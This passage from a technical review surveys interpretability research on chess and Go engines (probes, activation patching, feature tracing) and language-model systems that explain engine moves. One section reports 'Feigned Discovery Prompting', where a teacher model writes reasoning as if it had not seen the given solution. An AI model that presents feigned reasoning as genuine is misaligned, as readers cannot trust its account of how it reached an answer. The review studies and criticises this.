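These two studies probed only for concepts that people had already named, so neither could find any ideas AlphaZero might have that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concept vectors without starting from human labels.

They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies

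$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the rejected line. If the chosen line steadily gains space and the others do not, a vector for space would meet this condition. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy a few inequalities, so the researchers added rejected lines that branch off at later steps and preferred vectors with few non-zero entries.

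Most of the candidate concepts were of little use, and the team used two filters to remove them. For the first, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this version learned more from those positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than activations from human games could. This filter is a weak test of whether a concept is new to people, because it compares positions from two sets of games and doesn't measure what players know.

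Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn move matters in a line where White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better in that line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would lose if the pawn had not moved. Provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is unusual. The grandmaster who studied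 this concept found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles and two in the last four.

The four players improved by only five, three, two and one puzzles, with 12 puzzles per round for three of them and 16 for the fourth. The study included a comparison with random positions for the early version of AlphaZero, but not for the grandmasters. They may have learned that AlphaZero often prefers an odd-looking quiet move, which would help on any puzzle of this kind. The study is good evidence that strong players can learn from AlphaZero's choices, but much weaker evidence that they learned the content of a particular vector.

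Schut and colleagues also tested whether such vectors affect play. They shifted the network's activations slightly towards the vector for a known strategic theme and counted how often AlphaZero then solved puzzles on that theme. It solved more of them, and the improvement was larger for vectors that had done better on held-out positions. This goes beyond probing because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the move.

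### What changing the activations adds

A probe can find a concept in a network even when the concept doesn't influence the network's choice, so its result is more convincing when a causal intervention supports it. Jenner and colleagues combined the two methods, and their intervention on Lc0 showed that the square of a future move mattered for the present one.

Lc0's network handles each square separately and copies information between squares using components called attention heads. Jenner and colleagues found one head, in the twelfth layer, that often connected the square where the player's second move would land with the square where the first would land. In the puzzle where a knight goes to g6 and a rook later gives mate on h4, it would carry information from h4 to g6. They set the one number that controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, to zero. In more than a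 tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18% would. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had much less effect.

A probe modelled on this head predicted the future move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe and intervention results are more convincing together, because the first shows that the network contains this information and the second shows that the network uses it.

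The results apply to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 2.5% that Lc0 solved and a weaker network did not. They did not test whether Lc0 compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this behavior varies greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead. If so, the explanation "the network looked ahead and found the mate" could accurately describe part of the network without explaining its move.

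Leela Zero, a Go program separate from Lc0, is the clearest example of the risk in trusting activations that look meaningful. A ladder is a chase across the board in which the attacker captures a group of stones, unless one of the defender's stones stands in the way. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) compared 50 pairs of positions with and without such a stone. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it.

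Du then copied activations from the second kind of position into the first. The network has 256 channels, each holding one number per point of the board in every layer. Copying a single channel in the first five layers (1,805 numbers) produced 79.9% of the full effect on the log probability, which corresponds to a fall in probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the full effect.

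Du found that changing some other channels did not affect the network's judgment, even though their plots seemed to show the ladder being played out across the board and so looked like evidence of internal search. The important channel responds to something that matters when there is a ladder, but it is not a ladder detector. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed, although the network's preferred moves changed completely.

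### Tracing a single decision

The experiments so far test one concept or component at a time. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow the whole computation behind a move in a recent Lc0 network. They approximated each layer with a large collection of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Then they removed features one at a time, measured how each removal changed the probability of a move and the strength of later features, and drew a graph of the important connections.

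Training these features uses no human labels, so people have to name them afterwards. The team looked at the squares where a feature was most active, wrote a rule for it and tested the rule on other positions. A feature for "opponent's knight" matched its rule perfectly. One for squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate matched its rule in 64.5% of the cases where it was active, and was active in 75.2% of the cases the rule covered. Some tactical features were active in fewer than 12% of the cases their rules covered, probably because the rules were broader than what the features respond to.

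In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. A human commentator would explain the mate by saying that a bishop on d3 protects the queen and that Black's rook cannot defend h7. The interventions support both parts:

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
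| Cut three features' link from the bishop's square to h7 | 23.4% |
| Push strongly against the same three features | 0.7% |
| Insert the feature for "rook defends this square" at h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

Cutting the bishop's link has a modest effect, and Lin and colleagues suggest that other features carry the same information. The 0.7% result is more striking but harder to interpret, because a strong push may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

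The last row of the table is the most interesting for explanation. The g2 pawn has nothing to do with the mate, yet removing its feature made the network choose the mating move with near certainty. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect, at 91.7%. If asked why the network hesitated, a commentary model would be unlikely to mention g2, because no annotator would think of it.

The network's dependence on the pawn is well supported, but the reason for it is less certain. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes the network overvalue defence. Two further tests changed the move probabilities in the direction this explanation predicts, but only by two to four percentage points, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. The team chose this position as a case study, so it doesn't show how often such odd dependencies occur.

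Across many positions, the 100 most influential features for the network's first-choice move and the 100 for its second choice overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network seems to assess each candidate move largely separately. An explanation of why it preferred one move to another would therefore have to draw on two mostly different sets of features.

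### Probing and generated commentary compared

| | Probing | Generated commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A frozen network's activations, and labels for a chosen concept | The position and the move, sometimes with an engine's scores or internal encoding |
| Output | A score for one concept at one layer | Sentences on any subject |
| Evidence | Better prediction than the controls on new positions; for use, an intervention | Similarity to human comments, or readers' ratings |
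| Typical failure | The network doesn't use the concept, or the probe reads something that accompanies it | The text is convincing but unrelated to the network's reasons |

The main limit of probing is that it can only find concepts someone has thought to test for. A probe won't detect the effect of a pawn on g2, for example, unless someone tests for it. Schut and colleagues and Lin and colleagues get around this by finding directions or features first, but a person still has to work out what they mean. Lin and colleagues found that language models struggle to do this reliably for chess features, even when given the board and the active squares. Commentary isn't limited to concepts chosen in advance, but nothing ties its words to the network.

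Probes also don't identify which concepts matter to a reader. In an ordinary position, dozens of concepts may be readable at once, and a list of them is no more an explanation than a printout of the search tree. An annotator picks the one or two that a reader needs. Models that take a network's activations as input are an attempt to select concepts in this way while still drawing on the network itself.

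In the invented position, a commentary model would probably write "attacks the knight" about the bishop's move to e4. Probes might well detect both that attack and the mating threat in the network's activations, but they would not show which one led to the move. Researchers could test this by running the network on the altered position, where Black's pawn is on g6 and the threat is gone, and copying the activations for h7, the king's escape square, into the original run. If the probability of the bishop move fell sharply, the network's choice would depend on information that the comment leaves out.

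## Giving the language model the engine's verdicts and concepts as text

A player who wants to understand an engine's move usually can't run experiments on the engine's network, but can run the engine and paste its output into a prompt. Many systems automate this. The engine analyses the position, a program writes out the engine's scores, lines of play or concepts as text, and a language model uses them to write an explanation. Cui and colleagues, for example, give the model a position with either a tree of engine moves or a list of concepts.

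The language model no longer has to find the best move or evaluate who is winning, but it still has to identify which parts of the engine's output matter and how they relate to each other.

### Tags from annotators, then from Leela

*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* describes an early version of this pipeline. Lee, Wu and colleagues collected 373,919 comments from GameKnot with their positions and moves, and trained the language model BART on them. The model also received tags giving the annotator's opinion of the move, from "excellent" to "blunder", any alternative moves the annotator suggested, the type of comment, its length, and any pronouns or names in it.

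The researchers labelled 610 to 1,800 comments by hand for each of the three main tags (quality, suggested moves and type of comment), then trained models to tag the rest. These models scored only 0.67 to 0.73 on test data, so many of the training tags were probably wrong.

When the finished system comments on a new move, Leela supplies its own best move as the suggested move. It also estimates the chance of winning after the move played and after the suggested move, and the difference determines the quality tag.

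If a GameKnot member praised a blunder, a model trained only on positions and comments would learn to praise such moves. In this system the comment carries the tag "good", so the model learns to associate praise with that tag. When Leela later tags a similar move as a blunder, the model writes what annotators write about blunders, so its verdict can be much better than the annotators' own.

The model's reasons don't improve in the same way. It has learned to write what an annotator who agreed with Leela's evaluation would probably write, but Leela's tags don't include the reasons for that evaluation. In one example, the model correctly marked a move as good but wrongly added that White couldn't move a rook on the open file and that the rook on e3 couldn't move either. Lee and colleagues found that such errors often concerned information missing from the input, such as future positions.

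Some of the model's errors contradicted its input, which listed every piece and its square. When given unfinished phrases such as "White's bishop on", it ranked the correct square as the most likely continuation 73% of the time. A version that received the same list of pieces without the tags or the game's move history reached 81%.

To test the whole system, the researchers showed short sequences of positions to crowdworkers who had first solved some checkmate puzzles. By majority vote, the crowdworkers preferred the system's comments to those of Jhamtani and colleagues' older model in 72% to 75% of the samples. They preferred them to those of a BART model that received the position and move but no tags in only 54% to 59%, depending on the type of comment. With 100 samples for each of the three types, none of the results against BART is clearly different from chance. Most of the improvement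 over the older model may therefore have come from the better language model and the larger archive. Like Jhamtani and colleagues, the researchers didn't evaluate comments about planning and rationale, which are the most likely to give reasons.

### Choosing concepts from Leela's network

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues try to supply some of the missing reasons. Their method, Concept-guided Chess Commentary, gives a language model a short list of the concepts a move affects most. It takes these concepts from the activations of Leela's network, but the language model receives them only as text.

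The method begins with labels from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation McGrath and colleagues also used. Later versions evaluate positions with a neural network, which has no separate components for features such as king safety. For each concept, the researchers fit a linear probe to layer 40 of Leela's network, using Stockfish's values as labels. In simplified form, the probe's weighted sum of the activations is the concept's score, s_c. The method computes this score before and after the move and takes the difference:

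$$\Delta_c = s_c(\text{after}) - s_c(\text{before})$$

It then passes the concepts that changed most to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes the comment.

The invented position from the earlier sections shows what GPT-4o gains from this. White's bishop moves from f3 to e4, where it attacks the knight on c2 and covers h7, so that a rook check on d8 would be mate. The scores in this table are also invented:

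| Concept | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's threats | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.9 |
| Black's king safety | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| White's mobility | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Material | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The program would give GPT-4o the information that White's threats have increased and Black's king is less safe. GPT-4o might then write, "The bishop attacks the knight on c2 and puts pressure on the Black king." This is better than the typical forum comment, "attacks the knight", because a reader knows to look at the king.

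But the scores don't identify h7 or d8. They also don't show that the two changes are connected because Black has to stop the mate and so has no time to save the knight. GPT-4o must work this out from the position. It could instead write that the king is in danger because Black's pawn has advanced to h6. That fits the same scores and sounds sensible, but the pawn was on h6 before the bishop moved, so its advance can't explain the change.

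Bhaskar and colleagues point out that the method takes the move as given. It can therefore comment on a move that Leela would never play. Since Leela didn't choose such a move, the concept scores describe only how its network represents the move's consequences.

### How people judged the comments

Kim and colleagues asked five people to rate comments on 50 moves:

| Comment written by | Correctness |
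|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o with engine scores | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o with concepts | 0.60 |
| Human annotators | 0.62 |

Engine scores alone helped only a little. A score can correct a comment that calls a bad move good, but it doesn't explain why the move is bad. The concepts brought GPT-4o's comments almost level with the human comments, which came from the chess site GameKnot, so matching them is a modest standard.

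Mentions of illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 0.46 to 0.20. This is a little surprising, because a concept score doesn't show where any piece stands. Perhaps a model told to write about king safety is less likely to fill the comment with invented variations.

Wrong evaluations did not become less common, even though engines are best at evaluation. One possible reason is that the concepts describe what a move changed, while an evaluation depends on the whole position. For example, a move may increase White's threats in a position that White is still losing. The raters may also have sometimes disagreed with the engine, as Lee and colleagues' crowdworkers did with Leela.

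GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The best models now play chess much better and probably refer less often to pieces that aren't on the board. The study doesn't show whether they would gain as much from a list of concepts as GPT-4o did.

Like other human ratings, these scores also don't show whether a comment matched anything in Leela's network.

### Training a small model on an engine's solutions

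A language model can also be trained on an engine's analysis, so that it works without the engine afterwards. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* to build C1, a model with 4 billion parameters that solves chess puzzles and writes out its reasoning.

Stockfish computes the principal variation for each puzzle. The teacher, a larger language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash), then receives the position, a list of the pieces and legal moves, the correct move and, except for mates in one, the principal variation. It also receives hints from the Lichess puzzle database, including the puzzle's difficulty rating and tactical themes such as "fork" or "pin".

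The teacher has to write four to ten sentences of reasoning that end in the correct move, as if it didn't know the answer. The prompt forbids any mention of the engine, the themes or having been given the solution. Tang and colleagues call this "Feigned Discovery Prompting". They wanted their small model to learn how to arrive at a solution, and worried that a teacher openly working from the answer would only justify it.

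C1 learned to reproduce about 39,600 of these texts from the position, without the hints or the engine's line. This raised its accuracy on 900 test puzzles from near zero to 40.9%. The researchers then had it attempt new puzzles repeatedly and trained it with a reward of 1 when its final move matched Stockfish's and 0 otherwise, which raised its accuracy to 48.1%. The teacher scored 40.8% when it had to solve the puzzles itself, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 76.7%. C1's ability is narrow, and Bhaskar and colleagues report that it lost all 32 full games it played in their tests.

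In smaller experiments with 8,000 training texts, the researchers changed what the teacher received:

| Change to the teacher's prompt | Puzzles solved by the trained model |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
| Add the engine's alternative lines | 17.6% |
| Remove the tactical themes | 17.3% |
| Stop asking it to pretend | 16.3% |

The second row suggests that more engine output doesn't always help. Tang and colleagues think the alternative lines distracted the teacher, because a puzzle normally has one good move. For a player studying an ordinary position, the alternatives may be the most useful part of the analysis. The experiment measured puzzle accuracy, so it doesn't show which prompt produced the best explanations.

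Tang and colleagues write that their method produces "faithful, grounded explanations", and by "faithful" they mainly mean close to the engine's line. The principal variation is better understood as a result of the engine's reasoning process, though they describe it as the process itself. Stockfish examined and rejected many other moves to find it. The teacher text replaces this search with a short account of how a grandmaster might have spotted the answer, so it can match every move of Stockfish's solution without describing how Stockfish found it.

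The text isn't a faithful record of the teacher's reasoning either, since the teacher had the answer from the start. Pretending otherwise evidently makes good training material, but it also trains C1 to write as if it were discovering a move, whether or not the written steps help it find one.

C1 writes its reasoning before its move, so the reasoning can influence the choice and might improve it. Researchers could test for this influence by changing a sentence in the reasoning and seeing whether the move changes. Tang and colleagues instead use the accuracy of the final move as a proxy for the quality of the reasoning. Both this measure and their reward give a correct move full credit even when the explanation before it is false.

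Training with rewards raised C1's accuracy from 51% to 65% on the easiest puzzles but lowered it from 26% to 22% on the hardest. The researchers suggest that the teacher's texts may not capture the logic of difficult positions. Each level had only 100 puzzles, so a drop of four correct answers is weak evidence by itself. However, training with rewards also helped less when the puzzles were mainly difficult, with a gain of 1.1 percentage points compared with 7.2 for a balanced set.

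### What the engine's output leaves open

When a language model writes an explanation from an engine's output, the verdict can be reliable while the reason is guesswork. If the prompt states that a move loses 200 centipawns and the model calls it a mistake, the verdict comes from the engine, but the model usually supplies the reason itself. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hallucinations on the Board* that a model with access to chess tools must still select the facts that matter, interpret them and assemble them into an explanation.

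The engine's numbers can also distort the choice of which moves to discuss. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* reports that one version of its system, which works with engine output put into words, wrote most about moves that changed the evaluation sharply, which were not necessarily the most important positionally. A routine recapture can change the evaluation more than a quiet move that decides the game twenty moves later.

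Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how well language models choose and connect reasons without an engine. In *GameCommBench*, they tested six models on chess, Go, soccer, basketball and the video game League of Legends. They split the analytical parts of each commentary into single claims and the logical links between them, such as cause or condition. A language model then checked each claim and link against the state of the game. A link counted as correct only if it was justified and both of its claims were true.

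On average, the six models scored 0.246, compared with 0.78 for human commentators. The models had little or no time to reason before writing. When allowed to reason at length on a sample of board-game positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.206 to 0.532, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.235 to 0.246. The checker also made mistakes, and agreed with human annotators on about 81% of its judgments of links.

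Zheng and colleagues call this measure "analytical faithfulness", but it tests whether the game supports the commentary. Engine output should raise the score, since it gives the model true statements to work with, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that the reasons in the commentary were the engine's.

A language model has to infer less when the prompt contains lines of play than when it contains scores. Suppose the prompt for the bishop move contains two lines. In one, Black moves the knight to b4 and White's rook gives mate on d8. In the other, Black pushes the g-pawn to stop the mate and White takes the knight. A competent language model can explain from these lines why the knight is lost, and a reader can check each step on the board. The explanation may also be faithful to the engine's search, though not to the network's evaluations at the end of each line.

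Concept scores provide weaker support. In the invented example, White could also attack the knight by moving the rook from d1 to d2. That might raise the score for White's threats by 0.8, nearly as much as the bishop move's 0.9. But the bishop would still be on f3, a check on d8 would not be mate, and Black could move the knight away. Both moves increase White's threats, so that increase can't be the whole reason for preferring one of them.

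Comparing the scores before and after a move can also miss preventive moves. If a king steps away before an attack starts, its safety score may hardly change, even though the score would have collapsed a few moves later had the king stayed. A network that looks ahead may already include the danger in the score before the move, and the comparison would then detect the improvement. Whether it does depends on what the network represents at layer 40, and a player reading the comment can't tell.

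*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tested how well several methods recognise six strategic concepts in a chess network. Recognition fell by 10% to 20% in games with randomised starting positions, where memorised openings don't help. The study also found that the representations that help the network win diverge from those that match human concepts. A program that ranks concepts by how much their scores change could therefore give a language model a list that makes sense to a player but has little to do with the move's strength.

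Researchers could check the list before giving it to the language model. They could compare the concept changes for the chosen move with those for the moves the engine rejected, which would show that "threats" doesn't separate the bishop move from the rook move. They could then shift the network's activations against the vector for Black's king safety, much as Schut and colleagues did with strategic themes, and measure whether the policy's probability for the bishop move changes. A concept that passed both tests would be much better supported as a reason for the move. The language model would still have to find the squares h7 and d8 itself.

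## Feeding the engine's internal activations to a language model

An engine's text output omits most of what its network computed. In 2026, two teams published systems that connect a language model to the activations of an Lc0 network. LLAMIA (September) converts the activations of one layer into extra input for the language model. QUEEN (October) lets the language model use activations from every layer as it generates text.

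### LLAMIA: one layer as 32 extra tokens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding. The model will accept any list of the right length, even one that corresponds to no word. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* describes how LLAMIA uses this to insert information from Lc0 into the input of Qwen3, an open language model. Lc0's network processes the position, and a small network called LatentBridge converts activations from layer 14 of 15 into 32 embeddings:

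$$(\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_{32}) = H(\mathbf{h})$$

Here h is the engine's internal state, H is LatentBridge, and each z contains 5,120 numbers in the largest version, the same as a word's embedding. The paper treats h as a single list of 1,024 numbers, but the layer produces 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The paper doesn't explain how the method combines the squares. If it averages them, it may discard some information about where things happen on the board.

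LLAMIA can call the engine as a tool several times while composing an answer. It can try a move, have Lc0 process the new position, take the move back and try another. Each call returns the embeddings and a text list of the engine's top moves with their probabilities and values.

Training has two stages. First, the researchers freeze Lc0 and the language model and train only LatentBridge, on 5 million positions. The loss falls as the embeddings make it easier for the language model to state Lc0's preferred moves and evaluations. Then they train LatentBridge and the language model together by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they earn a high reward. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and the training program compares each answer's reward R with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

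$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose eight comments on a game score 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A comment that scores 0.8 has an A of 2, so training makes its words more likely, while one that scores 0.5 has an A of −1, so its words become less likely.

The embeddings therefore come to carry whatever helps the language model earn rewards. The tasks include predicting the moves of human players, estimating how difficult or interesting a puzzle is, explaining single moves and narrating whole games. For explanations and narration, the reward comes mainly from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judges the text. GPT-4o also receives Lc0's best lines of play, so the reward depends partly on whether the text agrees with the engine's analysis. But those lines don't include the network's reasons for preferring a move, so the reward can't measure whether the text states those reasons correctly.

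### The verbalization debt

The researchers trained a text-only version, LLAMIA-Verb, to measure how much the activations add. It has the same language model, engine, training data and rewards, but no embeddings from Lc0. They call the difference in performance between the two versions the "verbalization debt", meaning what is lost by putting the engine's state into words.

| Version (14 billion parameters) | Commentary | Puzzle interest | Human moves predicted |
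|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 0.13 | 0.07 | 34% |
| Text only (LLAMIA-Verb) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 45% |
| Text and activations (LLAMIA) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 53% |
| Activations only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 53% |
| Text and activations, 8 of 32 embeddings swapped | 0.63 | 0.38 | 50% |

The commentary score is GPT-4o's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The puzzle interest score is the correlation between the model's ranking of puzzles and a ranking based on Lichess users' votes. The paper's tables give different scores for some other tasks (LLAMIA's score for puzzle difficulty is 0.71 in one and 0.67 in another), but the same scores for these two.

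GPT-4o's rating is both the training reward and the evaluation measure for commentary, so LLAMIA may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly. However, LLAMIA-Verb could have learned this too, and LLAMIA's commentary also had more word overlap with the human narration (58.0 compared with 33.2). This makes LLAMIA's advantage more credible, but a human simulator would also score well on word overlap, because it would write what a human narrator would say.

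The last row of the table reports a test of whether LLAMIA benefits from Lc0's information or merely from having 32 extra places in its input. The researchers retrained it with some of the embeddings replaced by those of unrelated positions. With eight of the 32 replaced, LLAMIA lost about a third of its advantage over the text-only version on both commentary and puzzle interest, so the content of the embeddings clearly matters. But eight was the largest number they tried, so the paper overstates the result when it describes a "collapse" towards LLAMIA-Verb. A replaced embedding also supplies false information, which may hurt performance more than missing information would.

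In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, the researchers replaced the Lc0 network with weaker ones and retrained LLAMIA each time. Its commentary score fell steadily, from 0.75 with a network rated about 2810 to 0.52 with one rated about 2000. Even with the weakest network, LLAMIA scored higher than LLAMIA-Verb, which scored 0.40 with text from the strongest. A similar system for Go, built on KataGo, also predicted human moves about ten percentage points better with activations than with text, but the researchers did not test its commentary.

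The paper's conclusion that verbalization is a structural bottleneck is stronger than its experiments support, because they measure only what one text format loses. The text gave mainly the top moves with their probabilities and evaluations, without concept scores like the ones Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o. A longer report might have reduced the debt. A better language model also gets more out of the text, at least for commentary, where GPT-5.1, with text access to Lc0 and no special training, scored 0.55, slightly more than the smallest LLAMIA. A stronger model did not help with puzzle interest, where GPT-5.1 scored only 0.10.

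The puzzle-interest result also seems to conflict with a probe that the researchers trained on the same layer of Lc0. The probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.07 with the users' votes, but it was probably just a poor probe, since it predicted only 14% of human moves, while Stockfish's first choice matches 39%. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks easily readable information about what people find interesting, and it remains unclear what information from the layer LLAMIA uses to rank the puzzles.

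### What twelve players thought of the commentary

The researchers also tested LLAMIA's commentary with chess players. They recruited 14 players rated at least 1700 from university clubs and kept the 12 who were good at telling engines from people in recorded games. Each player compared comments by LLAMIA and LLAMIA-Verb on 15 positions without knowing which system had written each comment.

The players preferred LLAMIA's comment in 72.2% of the 180 judgments and had no preference in 10%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated LLAMIA's comments 4.30 for accuracy and 4.20 for insight, compared with 3.20 and 2.50 for LLAMIA-Verb's. The researchers expected the gap in insight to be larger because they believe that text preserves what is happening on the board but loses why a move is strong. They describe the two systems' factual accuracy as comparable, but a 1.1-point difference is large. Some of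 LLAMIA's apparent insight may come from making fewer errors.

In a further test, the players read a comment and then estimated who was winning. In simple positions, their estimates correlated about equally well with Stockfish's evaluation whether LLAMIA (0.82) or LLAMIA-Verb (0.79) had written the comment. In complex positions, the correlation was 0.69 with LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 with LLAMIA-Verb's, and only 0.15 with no comment. There were just five positions at each level, but the gap between the two systems in complex positions is too large to dismiss easily.

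The researchers take this as their clearest evidence that information gets lost in verbalization. But an evaluation is easy to put into words, and LLAMIA-Verb received Lc0's evaluations as numbers. Its readers did badly because the model failed to pass on an evaluation it had been given. The researchers' analysis of how the models use the engine supports this explanation. LLAMIA-Verb mostly adopted the engine's top recommendation on every task, whereas LLAMIA, when commenting on games, most often tried out alternative moves and compared the results. Part of the debt may therefore arise because LLAMIA-Verb did not learn to use the text well.

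Giving a reader a better idea of who is winning is useful, and probably what most players want, but it doesn't show that the reasons in the comment were Lc0's. The paper also describes LLAMIA as giving other language models "faithful access" to the engine, meaning that more of the engine's information reaches them.

### QUEEN: attention to every layer

QUEEN, the model built by Bhaskar and colleagues, combines a more recent Lc0 network, which they call Leela, with SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. Sixteen blocks added between the language model's layers bring the total to about 4 billion parameters. Each block connects to a different stage of Leela, so the language model's early layers draw on Leela's early layers and its later layers draw on Leela's later ones.

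The blocks use cross-attention, a method for letting one network select information from another. For each token, a block compares the language model's current state with Leela's activations for all 64 squares and gives each square a weight. It then adds a weighted sum of the squares' information to the language model's state. In simplified form:

$$\mathbf{d}' = \mathbf{d} + \tanh(\alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{64} a_s \mathbf{v}_s$$

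Here d is the language model's state before the block and d′ its state afterwards, v_s is the information from square s, and the weights a_s add up to 1. The number α starts at zero, so the block initially changes nothing, and training gradually increases its effect. When QUEEN writes about the bishop on e4 in the invented position, a block could give most of the weight to e4 and h7. LLAMIA's language model, by contrast, has to extract such details from 32 embeddings that stay the same whatever it is writing about.

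At first the language model can't interpret Leela's activations, so Bhaskar and colleagues taught it with questions about the board. A program generated the questions and answers, in four stages:

| Stage | Typical question | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Current moves | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Future board | After bishop to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
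| Future moves | After pawn to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

The questions about the future describe up to eight moves in words, and the language model must work out the resulting position. Leela and the language model stay frozen, and training changes only the connecting blocks and the embeddings of some new tokens for squares and pieces. After training, the language model can read the board very accurately from Leela's activations. But a program can answer all these questions from the rules of chess, so the training does not teach the language model how Leela evaluates a move.

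The team also tried a design closer to LLAMIA's, which turned activations from all of Leela's layers into 64 embeddings, one for each square. This design was almost as accurate on the first three stages and about three percentage points less accurate on the last, so the choice of connection made only a modest difference, at least for reading the board.

### Seven rounds of merged explanations

To give the model examples of explanations, Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 15,000 positions. They discarded analyses that recommended illegal or poor moves and trained the model on the remaining 8,602. The trained model wrote fluently but often recommended bad moves, and its estimated rating was 1782.

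They then improved it with a method that resembles an engine's search. The value of a position for the player to move depends on the values of the positions one move later:

$$V(\text{position}) = \max_{m} \left[ -V(\text{position after } m) \right]$$

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Suppose the model considers three moves and evaluates the resulting positions, from the opponent's side, as −0.5, +0.2 and +0.6. The first move is best, so the original position is worth +0.5 to the player.

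QUEEN's training applies this rule to explanations as well as numbers. The current model analyses a position, suggests three promising moves, and writes a separate explanation of each resulting position. A larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges these into one explanation of the original position that covers why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. Training on the merged texts teaches the next version of the model to write this kind of explanation directly, without the separate explanations or the merging step.

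Stockfish does much of the quality control. If all three suggested moves are poor, it replaces the worst with its own choice. If the model makes a mistake in one of the resulting positions, the procedure restarts from that position. Stockfish also discards a merged explanation if its line of play is worse than the model's original line. Each round started from roughly 400,000 positions and produced between 150,000 and 285,000 training texts.

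Over seven rounds, the model's estimated rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Each estimate comes from only 32 games and is probably uncertain by a hundred points or more. The drop in the fifth round may therefore be noise, but the total rise of 915 points is far too large to be explained that way.

Two ablations (experiments that leave out one component) show what the model's strength depends on. The researchers ran them before the seven rounds, when the full model was rated 1782 and found a sound first move in 73.9% of test puzzles. That share fell to 9.7% when they replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, and to 1.3% when they left out the board questions. Both reduced versions lost all their games. The written list contained the same position, so the model's strength depends on how Leela processed it.

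GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to be less important. In another version, the first explanations came from templates that describe changes in Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. That version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the main version.

### Stronger moves, weaker concepts

Bhaskar and colleagues compared QUEEN with three general-purpose models, all set to reason at length, and with C1, the puzzle solver that Tang and colleagues trained on texts written from Stockfish's solutions. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points according to Stockfish. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the prose from 1 to 5 for conceptual coherence (correct use of chess concepts).

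| Model | Estimated rating | Puzzles: sound first move | Puzzles: whole line sound | Conceptual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
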